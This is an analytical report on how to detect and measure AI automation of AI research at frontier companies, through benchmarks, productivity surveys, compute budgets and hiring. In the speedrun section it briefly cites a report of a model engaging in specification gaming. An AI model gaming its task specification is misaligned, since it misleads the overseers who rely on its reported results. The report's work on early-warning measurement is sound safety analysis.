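The agents in InnovationEval made little progress even though they had a clear score to improve, as in the weak-to-strong project. This also complicates the common explanation that AI does well whenever a computer can check the answer. There may have been less easy improvement left in InnovationEval, where the agents had to beat a strong existing technique. In the weak-to-strong project, two people working for a week had left most of the gap open.

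Results from "speedruns", contests to train a small model as quickly as possible, also vary a lot between models. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect asked agents without internet access to reduce the number of training steps for a small language model. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but every successful ingredient resembled something in the research literature. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a speedrun with an image classifier, in which Fable 5 beat the existing record with new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made only shallow changes.

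For comparison, *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters that people developed while working on a language-model speedrun. Muon cut training time by 21%.

### How much does invention matter?

Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. AI is already good at that kind of work. If Anthropic is right, AI could speed up research a lot without inventing anything as important as the transformer.

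Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect fast progress wherever a computer can check success, such as in making existing systems run more cheaply. They don't expect an intelligence explosion, because the slowest parts of research would hold back the rest.

Past algorithmic progress offers evidence for both sides. Trial and error, which suits AI, may account for much of the gain from better data, but Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the algorithmic gain up to 2023 to just two changes. With chips fixed, a company couldn't make up for a shortage of new methods by scaling up, so the shortage would probably slow progress more than it does now.

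### What saturated benchmarks do to early warning

Once models score near the maximum, a benchmark can't show whether progress is speeding up, because a much better model gets almost the same score. SWE-bench and CORE-Bench have both reached this point. A harder test helps, but it starts a new series of scores. METR did not rerun pre-2023 models on its revised tasks, so it had to join old estimates to new ones to get a long-run trend.

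Adding longer tasks would extend the range of METR's measurements, but models would eventually reach the new limit too. Suppose METR could measure horizons of up to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, models would reach that limit in about 13 months if the horizon doubled every four months, and in about 23 months if it doubled every seven. Timing one person on a 160-hour task would take a month.

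Forecasts already extend well past anything METR can measure. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Similarly, a 16-hour horizon in April 2026 that doubled every four months would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of work, two years later. If tests don't keep up, the best evidence on whether this is happening will come from inside companies.

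A test of invention that relies on a known discovery stops working once models have been trained on that discovery. InnovationEval worked on Sol and Fable 5 because SDPO was new to them, but it can't test invention in later models trained on the SDPO paper. Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries. *Into the Unknown* (2026) avoids the need for a known answer by giving agents 15 open problems, each with a published paper, its code and data, and a follow-up direction suggested by the paper's author. However, a person has then already made part of the choice about what to investigate.

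### The clearest sign

The clearest sign of AI research skill would be an AI system finding a new method, without prior knowledge of it, that substantially improved a frontier model or reduced the compute needed to train it. Prior knowledge would weaken the evidence because a model that has read about a method can appear to discover it, as GPT-6 Astra did. Results from small models would also be weaker evidence, since gains in small models often shrink in large ones.

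Anthropic's August result is probably the closest so far. The agents' method beat experienced researchers' ideas and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, but a frontier training run would be a much bigger jump in scale, and the aim was to make models safer, not to make training more efficient. Sol's work on Luna did contribute to a real product, but OpenAI has not reported that Sol used a new method.

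A company could look for this warning sign by recording where each idea in its training recipe came from, then training comparable models with and without the ideas that AI supplied. It would have to do this at several model sizes, giving both versions the same compute and equally careful tuning. If the tuning were unequal, the AI's ideas could look better only because agents had spent longer adjusting them.

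## How much more do researchers get done with AI?

Staff at the leading AI companies now produce several times as much code as they did before AI agents. It is harder to tell how much more research they do. Estimates for Anthropic in the spring of 2026 range from about 1.5 times to four times as much. These are estimates of labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now do with it.

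### What the companies have reported

Anthropic published internal figures in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, and again that September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. OpenAI also published internal figures that September.

| Measure | Company | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that AI writes | Anthropic | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
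| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | Anthropic | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | Anthropic | About 26%, November 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that AI leads | Anthropic | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Days of agent work per day of human work | OpenAI | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |
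| Experiments per active experimenter | OpenAI | Tracking began in January 2025 | Record high, August 2026 |

Code per engineer at Anthropic was flat for four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when agents could work alone for longer. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, puts the figure at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times after that.

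The share of research that AI leads has grown even faster. In the latest figure, Anthropic says Claude leads 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People supervise this work only at a high level, and they do the rest either alongside the AI or by themselves.

A share like this can rise without AI replacing any human work. Suppose people are closely involved in 99 of every 100 units of research, and AI leads the other one. If AI then takes on 34 extra units that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, its share rises from 1% to 26% (35 of 134 units), even though people still do everything they did before.

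At least some of what AI does is extra work. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its staff in August 2025, they said that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including exploratory work and "nice-to-have" tools such as interactive dashboards. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so they shouldn't count as four years of labour saved.

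Agents still need a good deal of help. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Counts of agent hours are the least informative of these figures, because one person can leave several agents running and use only part of what they produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve. They also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the gains don't come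 only from hiring more productive people.

### A tenfold speed-up in one part of the job

Suppose a research project takes ten working days. The researcher spends five days writing code, waits two days for an experiment to run on the company's chips, and spends three days deciding what to test and interpreting the results. AI then makes the coding ten times as fast and changes nothing else.

Coding now takes half a day, so the project takes 5.5 days. It is 1.8 times as fast as before, not ten times. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take five days. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

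speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original project time spent on the part that got faster, and s is how many times faster that part became. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the whole project becomes 1.2 times as fast if coding originally took a fifth of the time, and 3.6 times as fast if it took four-fifths.

The researcher's output may increase more than the speed of each project, because they can start a second project during the two days of waiting. Their own working time per project has fallen from eight days to three and a half, so they could take on 2.3 times as many projects. But each project still needs its two days on the chips. If the chips were already busy all the time and the company can't get more, it will finish no more projects than before unless the experiments need less chip time.

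As Anthropic's staff merged more code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. AI may also relieve some of these bottlenecks. Anthropic has an automated reviewer that checks every proposed code change. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Agents also save time that counts of code don't measure, because researchers wait less often for a colleague's help. OpenAI noticed that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of its main technical support channels. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

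### Can eight times the code mean twice the research?

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects in the same way. When code takes less effort to write, they may prefer projects that use more of it. For example, they might build a better testing tool instead of thinking harder about which test to run. Thomas Kwa allows for this and argues that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code probably means its researchers get more than twice as much done.

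His simplest model is

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by the square root of eight, which is 2.83.

The gain in research is between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code is a good or a poor replacement for other work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers with faster tools will shift their time away from coding. To produce eight times the code, they must then have become about 23 times as fast at it, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they will spend most of their time coding and need to be only about five times as fast. If code could not replace other work at all, code output could never have more than doubled.

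The result is less secure if a line of code is worth less than it used to be. AI may speed up routine code much more than code where mistakes are costly. Under this assumption, Kwa got gains of 2.33 to 2.66. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, developers added an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code is longer than it needs to be by that central factor, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain in research falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, since AI was already writing most of the code when output was only 2.5 times the old level.

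Code that works but barely matters is a harder problem. Kwa's colleagues at METR now make diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redo an entire statistical analysis just to check one thing. Kwa assumes in his models that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. If they partly do what is fun or convenient, the models will overstate the gain.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a lower guess in October 2025. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. One reader objected that good companies check the quality of code before they merge it. The objection is reasonable. METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI code changes that pass a benchmark's tests, but this finding is less relevant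 here because Anthropic's figure counts only code that passed review. However, reviewers check whether code works and is easy to maintain, so they can still approve code of little value, such as a dashboard that nobody needs.

Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, though he notes that others at METR disagree. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by sorting a sample of its merged code by purpose and checking how much of it contributed to a result anyone used.

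### Asking people, and testing them

METR's 2025 trial is the main reason to be cautious about researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. METR recruited open-source software developers and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower.

The slowdown result is now out of date, since the trial used AI from the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa also attributes part of the result to developers' inexperience with AI. The gap between how much developers thought AI helped and its measured effect is still relevant, because companies continue to rely on what staff tell them.

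METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that it had become harder to recruit and keep developers. More of them refused to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The follow-up therefore misses the people and tasks for which AI probably helps most, and its estimates of the speedup will tend to be too low. This kind of trial gets less reliable as AI gets more useful, which limits its value as a warning sign.

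A cheaper method is to study records of what people did with AI. Also in February, METR published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats the method as a way to find an upper limit. It covers only work that people chose to do with AI, and without AI they might have done some of that work differently or skipped it.

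METR also surveyed technology workers. According to a summary by ClawdBytes (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected such a gap, because people drift towards tasks that AI makes easy. METR reports that on one version of the question about value, respondents thought AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group it looked at, perhaps because they had the trial in mind.

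Anthropic's best-known figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked only about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the work, such as dashboards, that they wouldn't have done without AI. The company believes the true gain was "somewhat lower" because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

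In May 2026, METR published a review of how Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey. Anthropic had cited the survey in its February 2026 risk report as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR considered the survey weak evidence for that because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR dropped this last complaint in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, but kept its other criticisms of the survey.

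METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Anthropic used the February survey to argue that there was little to worry about, while the March survey suggests that research labour has already sped up enormously. Doubts about the February survey are also reasons to be cautious about the March one, although the March survey had a larger sample.

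### What a fourfold uplift would imply

Ryan Greenblatt considers what the March figure would imply in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thinks the figure is very unlikely to be true in the strong sense. If he came to believe it, he would shorten his median forecast for full automation of coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

The strong sense, as he defines it, is that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI and have every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. "Four times as productive" could also mean at least two weaker things. One is that the company would be equally happy with four times as many employees, which is worth much less because people working in parallel get in each other's way. Another is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which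 is weaker because that work included tasks people took on only because AI made them easy. Greenblatt also warns against inferring uplift from the share of work that AI does, since people are not necessarily ten times as productive when AI does 90% of the work.

He then estimates what a true fourfold uplift would do to AI progress. In his formula, the pace of software progress is proportional to

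(labour speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, making labour four times as fast makes software progress 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast. He is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress between about 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

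The table applies his formula to several estimates of uplift. The last column shows what would happen if training runs also stopped growing, as they would with fixed hardware. In every column, 1 is the pace without AI assistance.

| Labour uplift | Where it comes from | Software progress | Overall progress | Overall progress if training runs stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's own guess | 1.27 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
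| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.66 | 1.44 | 1.10 |
| 4 | Median answer in Anthropic's poll | 2.14 | 1.76 | 1.43 |
| 5.3 | Uplift needed to double overall progress | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.67 |

If Greenblatt's guess is right, the help researchers were getting from AI in the spring of 2026 would not have made up for the loss of growth in training compute, so progress on fixed chips would have been slower than it was before AI assistance. Even a fourfold uplift would have raised the rate of progress by less than half.

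Anthropic has been using a different conversion. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or about a 40-fold uplift as measured by the poll. Greenblatt doubts this estimate and asks Anthropic to publish the model behind it. The disagreement matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold in its risk assessments.

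Anthropic's statements about its overall pace don't establish the size of the uplift either. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from 5% six months earlier. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. If Greenblatt's formula is roughly right, an overall speed-up below twofold could result from any uplift up to about fivefold.

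Giving outsiders more access may not resolve this quickly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR saw a good deal of non-public evidence, and Anthropic then redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

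### Experiments per unit of compute

Experiments are closer to research than code is, so OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher looks like a better sign. But it depends on two things, which a simple identity separates:

experiments per researcher = (experiments ÷ chip-hour) × (chip-hours ÷ researcher)

Only a rise in the first term means that the company is getting more out of its chips. The second term rises whenever compute grows faster than staff, as it did at OpenAI. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's compute spending per employee grew about 1.6-fold a year, based on the growth rates Ho and Whitfill used. If the size of a typical experiment and the share of compute used for experiments had stayed the same, experiments per researcher would have risen by about 60% a year without help from AI.

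The record month was also unusual because OpenAI imposed security restrictions on its most capable model, Astra, on 7 August. Over the following week, the number of chips it devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number for other models rose by 17%, which offset most of the fall. If those other models were smaller, the same chips could have run more experiments even if researchers had not become more productive.

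The first term, experiment throughput per unit of compute, is the number of experiments a company completes per chip-hour used to run them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments a month on 10 million chip-hours, and a year later runs 3,000 a month on 30 million. The number of experiments has tripled, but throughput is still 100 experiments per million chip-hours. If the company had run the 3,000 experiments on the original 10 million chip-hours, throughput would have tripled to 300.

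With fixed hardware, only growth in throughput per chip-hour can last. A company can raise its raw count of experiments for a while by taking chips away from customers, but this leaves throughput per chip-hour unchanged. That measure would also help show whether informative experiments have to grow along with the largest models. It will stay flat if they do, and rise if better algorithms let the same test use less compute.

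A company could raise the measure just by running smaller experiments, so the measure should compare experiments of similar size. A simple count would also treat near-identical reruns, like those in Epoch AI's test of invention, as new experiments. Throughput could also fall while research sped up, because a company whose AI got better at choosing experiments might learn more from fewer of them.

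A company could deal with most of this by recording the question each experiment was meant to answer, then counting how many questions were settled per million chip-hours. It should also track how busy its chips are. Agents that schedule experiments better can raise throughput by putting idle chips to work, but only until no chips are idle. A rise that continued after that point would be much stronger evidence that AI was improving the research itself.

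## What would hiring and computing budgets reveal?

If AI systems can do a researcher's work for less than a researcher costs, we should see companies spend less on salaries and more on computing. They should also use a larger share of their chips to run AI researchers, which would show up as inference for internal research. Companies already track payroll and chip use, so these signs don't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity.

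Budgets record only what a company pays for. In a software-only explosion, the same chips would do more and more work for the same money. Budgets could therefore show AI taking over research without showing whether research was speeding up.

### An invented company

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose three measures of this shift. Headcount is the number and seniority of AI researchers, team by team. It leaves out people who build products on finished models, and staff in areas such as marketing and law. Compute distribution is how a company divides its computing among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (such as coding and research agents) and customers. The capital share is a simple ratio:

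capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending

Total R&D spending includes salaries, compute and all other research costs.

The table shows three possible versions of an invented company's next year. Under "replacement", the stock of chips is fixed and AI takes over the work of 800 researchers. Under "growth", the company doubles its computing and hires 600 more researchers, but AI's share of the research doesn't grow. Under "growth with AI", the company expands just as much and also uses AI for much more of the research. Money is in billions of dollars.

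| | Start | Replacement | Growth | Growth with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Researchers' pay | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Final training runs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Experiments and data | 2.9 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Internal inference | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Serving customers | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Other R&D costs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
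| Capital share | 58% | 70% | 68% | 69% |
| Internal inference, share of all compute | 2% | 15% | 2% | 13% |

In the replacement case, all three measures move as the theory predicts. But the capital share rises almost as much in the growth case, simply because the company buys chips faster than it hires people. In the case of growth with AI, headcount is misleading because it rises by 30% even though AI does far more of the research.

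Spending on internal inference distinguishes the scenarios best. The company initially spends 4 cents on it for every dollar it spends on serving customers. That figure doesn't change in the growth scenario, but it rises to 45 cents under replacement and 33 cents under growth with AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend comparing these two kinds of spending because it helps distinguish automation from company growth.

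### A capital share with little room to rise

The capital share was rising long before AI could do much research. For OpenAI, Ho and Whitfill used growth rates of 2.3-fold a year for staff and 3.7-fold for compute spending. If compute starts at two-thirds of research spending and pay per person stays the same, those rates raise the capital share to 76% within a year, with no contribution from AI. Whitfill and Wu's data on four companies also show the share rising as far back as 2014.

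At the largest companies, the capital share may also be close to its maximum. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic just under $10 billion. That is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. The company had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, according to Mentat's short online note *The first frontier lab files*, so it was spending about $8 million a year on compute per employee.

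Suppose two-thirds of this compute goes to R&D and 2,500 of the employees are researchers who cost $1 million each. If we ignore other costs, the capital share is already 91%. Replacing all of these researchers with AI would raise it by only nine points, and buying more chips would also raise it.

Outsiders can't calculate the share properly. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but it can't separate out staff costs for Anthropic. Compute of all kinds made up 57% to 70% of total spending at the three companies in 2025. Staff costs also include pay in shares, so a company's labour bill can rise with its valuation even if it hires nobody and its staff do no more work. Fees paid to outside specialists who write training data may not count as labour.

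### Hiring could rise before it falls

AI that does part of a researcher's job can make researchers more worth hiring. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year and runs one project worth $1.2 million to the company. With AI agents, the same person can run four such projects, using $1 million of inference. The company's net gain from hiring that person rises from $0.2 million to $2.8 million. A sensible company would keep hiring until it ran out of good projects.

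This would end once AI could also choose and direct the projects. A new hire would then add almost nothing, even if the same person would have been valuable a year earlier. Chan, Padarath and colleagues make a similar argument, citing the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. They expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so headcount could stay high or rise as long as research still depends on people for something, such as high-level direction. Hiring could therefore boom even after AI has automated most research tasks, and might fall too late to serve as a warning.

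With fixed chips, the hiring boom would probably end sooner. Four projects need more computing than one, and a company that can't buy more chips would soon run out of capacity for the extra experiments. Its AI systems could also propose enough experiments to use all the available compute without any new staff, particularly if σ is low and extra labour, whether human or AI, achieves little without extra compute.

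The available figures so far are consistent with AI complementing human labor. Epoch AI's data imply that headcount has been growing about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic. Anthropic's study of its own employment, by Wilmers and colleagues, found that human attention limited what agents could achieve, which is a reason to hire more people.

Anthropic still has few employees for its revenue. Mentat notes that Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue passed $30 billion a year, more than six times as many as Anthropic had at a similar revenue. This is poor evidence that AI explains the difference, for two reasons. Anthropic rents much of its computing, so many of the people who build and run its data centres work for other companies. It also reached that revenue much faster than companies can usually hire.

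Total headcount is an even weaker indicator of changes in research. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A company growing this fast needs salespeople, lawyers and support staff regardless of what happens in its research. If it hired 2,000 such employees while AI replaced 500 researchers, its headcount would rise by 1,500.

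Outsiders may not know how many people an AI company employs. Since the end of 2023, market research firms' estimates of OpenAI's headcount have been about twice those in press reports. With estimates this far apart, OpenAI could lose a third of its staff without outsiders being sure of it.

### Job postings, seniority and pay

Job postings are public and appear before anyone is hired, so they could give earlier warning than headcount. They also show which skills a company still wants. AI has made the most progress in engineering and the least in choosing research directions, so if it is replacing staff, postings should fall first for junior engineers, then for people who run experiments, and only later for research leaders. A company that cut all of these postings at once would more likely be saving money than replacing staff with AI.

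Job postings are easy to misread, however. A company may fill twenty jobs from one advertisement, leave an old advertisement up, or recruit its most senior researchers privately. Junior hiring could also fall because experienced staff would rather direct AI agents than train new people, even though the company still needs those people in the long run.

Pay should move with the value of the work that only people can do. If AI complements researchers, pay for the best should rise, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest watching for a wider gap between top performers and the rest. The gap could show up in salaries or in the computing budgets that researchers receive. But competition between companies for a few famous researchers would also widen it. It would be more worrying if pay fell for researchers of a given seniority while the company was growing.

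A hiring freeze is stronger evidence when the company can easily afford to hire. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the company's stock market filing, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. If Anthropic stopped hiring researchers, a shortage of money would be an unlikely explanation. A freeze at a company struggling to pay for its chips would be much weaker evidence.

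The most convincing evidence from hiring would be a company making the same progress with far fewer researchers. In their paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's human researchers. If a company lost half its research staff and its algorithms kept improving at the old rate on the same chips, something else would have to be doing the work of those who left.

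### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is the most detailed public account of how a leading company spends its computing budget. Press reports gave figures of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research that year. OpenAI had spread the cost of research compute over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Training and research together then come to about $5 billion (74% of the total), compared with $1.8 billion (26%) for serving customers. Final training runs for released models cost only about $0.5 billion.

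These numbers are rough. They come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguished training from research. The numbers also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years instead of two, R&D compute would have been $6 billion.

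Two years later, Anthropic's IPO filing showed a similar split. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic between those two dates, yet both companies devoted roughly 70% of their compute to R&D. This suggests that the split between research and customers is too coarse to reveal automation. A company could move half of its research compute from experiments to running AI researchers without changing that split. The two figures come from different companies, however, so they don't show that the split stayed constant at either one.

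Even a separate figure for internal inference could overstate AI labour. Developers run models to write synthetic training data, and in reinforcement learning a model produces many attempts at a task so that training can reward the good ones. Denain and Wu (2026) describe reinforcement learning as heavy on inference for this reason in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. If a company shifted from ordinary pretraining to reinforcement learning, its chips would spend much more time running models, even though no model had taken over a researcher's work. Only inference that does work a researcher would otherwise have done should count as AI labour.

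The share of compute that goes to experiments can also change because a company is copying its rivals. Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since they can learn from others which ideas work. Denain and Wu found some support for this at MiniMax, where final training runs took a larger share of R&D compute than at OpenAI, but little support at Z.ai. Without the estimated cost of its video models, MiniMax's share would be close to those of the other two companies.

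### When the bill changes but the chips don't

Spending is a poor measure of how much computing a company does. The Chinese news site TMTPost reported in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) that Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48% in the second. The $9.9 billion total included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than the same computing under a long contract, so part of the increase came from higher prices.

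Revenue also affects the ratio. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, so compute cost 55% of revenue in that period. If the second-quarter share was 48%, the first-quarter share must have been well above 55%. The ratio fell sharply and then rose again within nine months, and neither change is evidence of who was doing the research.

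Fixed hardware would make a company's computing budget easier to interpret, because any chip running an AI researcher would be unavailable for customers, training or experiments. If a company gave chips to its own agents while customers were waiting to pay for computing, it would be giving up revenue because it expected the agents' research to be worth more.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails. A company that believes this might devote a large part of its chips to AI research well before the research was any good. The shift would then be an early sign of what the company hoped for, but only weak evidence of what would happen, because the company could be wrong.

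### How many AI workers could the chips support?

Chan and colleagues got their figure of 20 million AI researchers by dividing the tokens that OpenAI's inference compute can generate in a day, about 10^13, by the tokens in one researcher's day of work, about 5 × 10^5.

The number of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times lower or higher, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million researchers. The last column of the table shows how much of OpenAI's inference compute would be needed to match 5,000 human researchers.

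| Tokens per researcher-day | AI workforce using all inference compute | Inference compute needed to match 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million | 0.0025% |
| 500,000 | 20 million | 0.025% |
| 5 million | 2 million | 0.25% |

If this is roughly right, AI could do as much work as a company's entire research staff without noticeably changing the company's compute budget. If an auditor waited for internal inference to reach, say, 10% of all inference, the AI workforce would by then be at least 40 times the size of the human one.

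The real share would be higher for several reasons. The estimate assumes that AI researchers need no more computing than today's models, but a company would probably use its largest models for research, and these use more computing per token than small ones. The token count also leaves out what the models read. Newer agents may think for longer, run several attempts at once and check each other's work. But even if all this raised the computing needed to a hundred times the central estimate, matching 5,000 people would take only 2.5% of the company's inference compute.

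A company with abundant AI researchers would soon want more chips for their experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development, projects that the leading company will use only 5% to 10% of its compute to run its AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate training data. The reasoning seems sound, since using more chips to run AI researchers achieves little once labour is abundant. The share of compute used to run them might therefore rise early and then level off, while the AI workforce kept growing because each worker needed less compute.

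Chan and colleagues say that at the current pace of efficiency gains, an automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They base this on the price of a given level of performance, which falls 9- to 900-fold a year. At those rates, 100-fold growth would take between eight months and two years. At Tadepalli's hardware-adjusted rate of 3.2-fold a year, it would take about four years.

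### Growth in chips

So far, companies have gotten more AI labour from new hardware as well as from better software. Chip sales grew about 2.5-fold a year, and total installed capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. Over the same year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, largely because newer chips are better suited to that work.

An observer who saw only the number of working agents could easily mistake this for a software explosion. It helps to split the growth into three parts:

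AI research labour = capacity to run agents × share used for internal research × work per unit of capacity

Suppose a company's agents do 30 times as much research work as they did a year earlier. If the company's computing capacity grew 4.6-fold, like the world's, and it doubled the share of that capacity used for research, these two changes account for a 9.2-fold increase. The remaining 3.3-fold increase comes from better software, which lets agents do more with the same computing. With fixed hardware, capacity would stop growing, and the share used for research can't exceed 100%, so only better software could keep increasing the agents' output for long.

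Growth in chips can also hide a change in software. Suppose a company makes its agents twice as efficient and keeps spending the same amount on them. It now has twice as much AI labour, which the feedback loop requires, but headcount, the capital share and the split of compute all stay the same. If the company is also buying chips rapidly, this doubling is hard to distinguish from growth due to the new chips. Growth in chips can also hide a stall in software, because the number of agents would keep rising for some time after software stopped improving.

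The expansion is likely to continue. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur $451.6 billion of these costs by the end of 2030. That averages over $100 billion a year, more than twice its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026.

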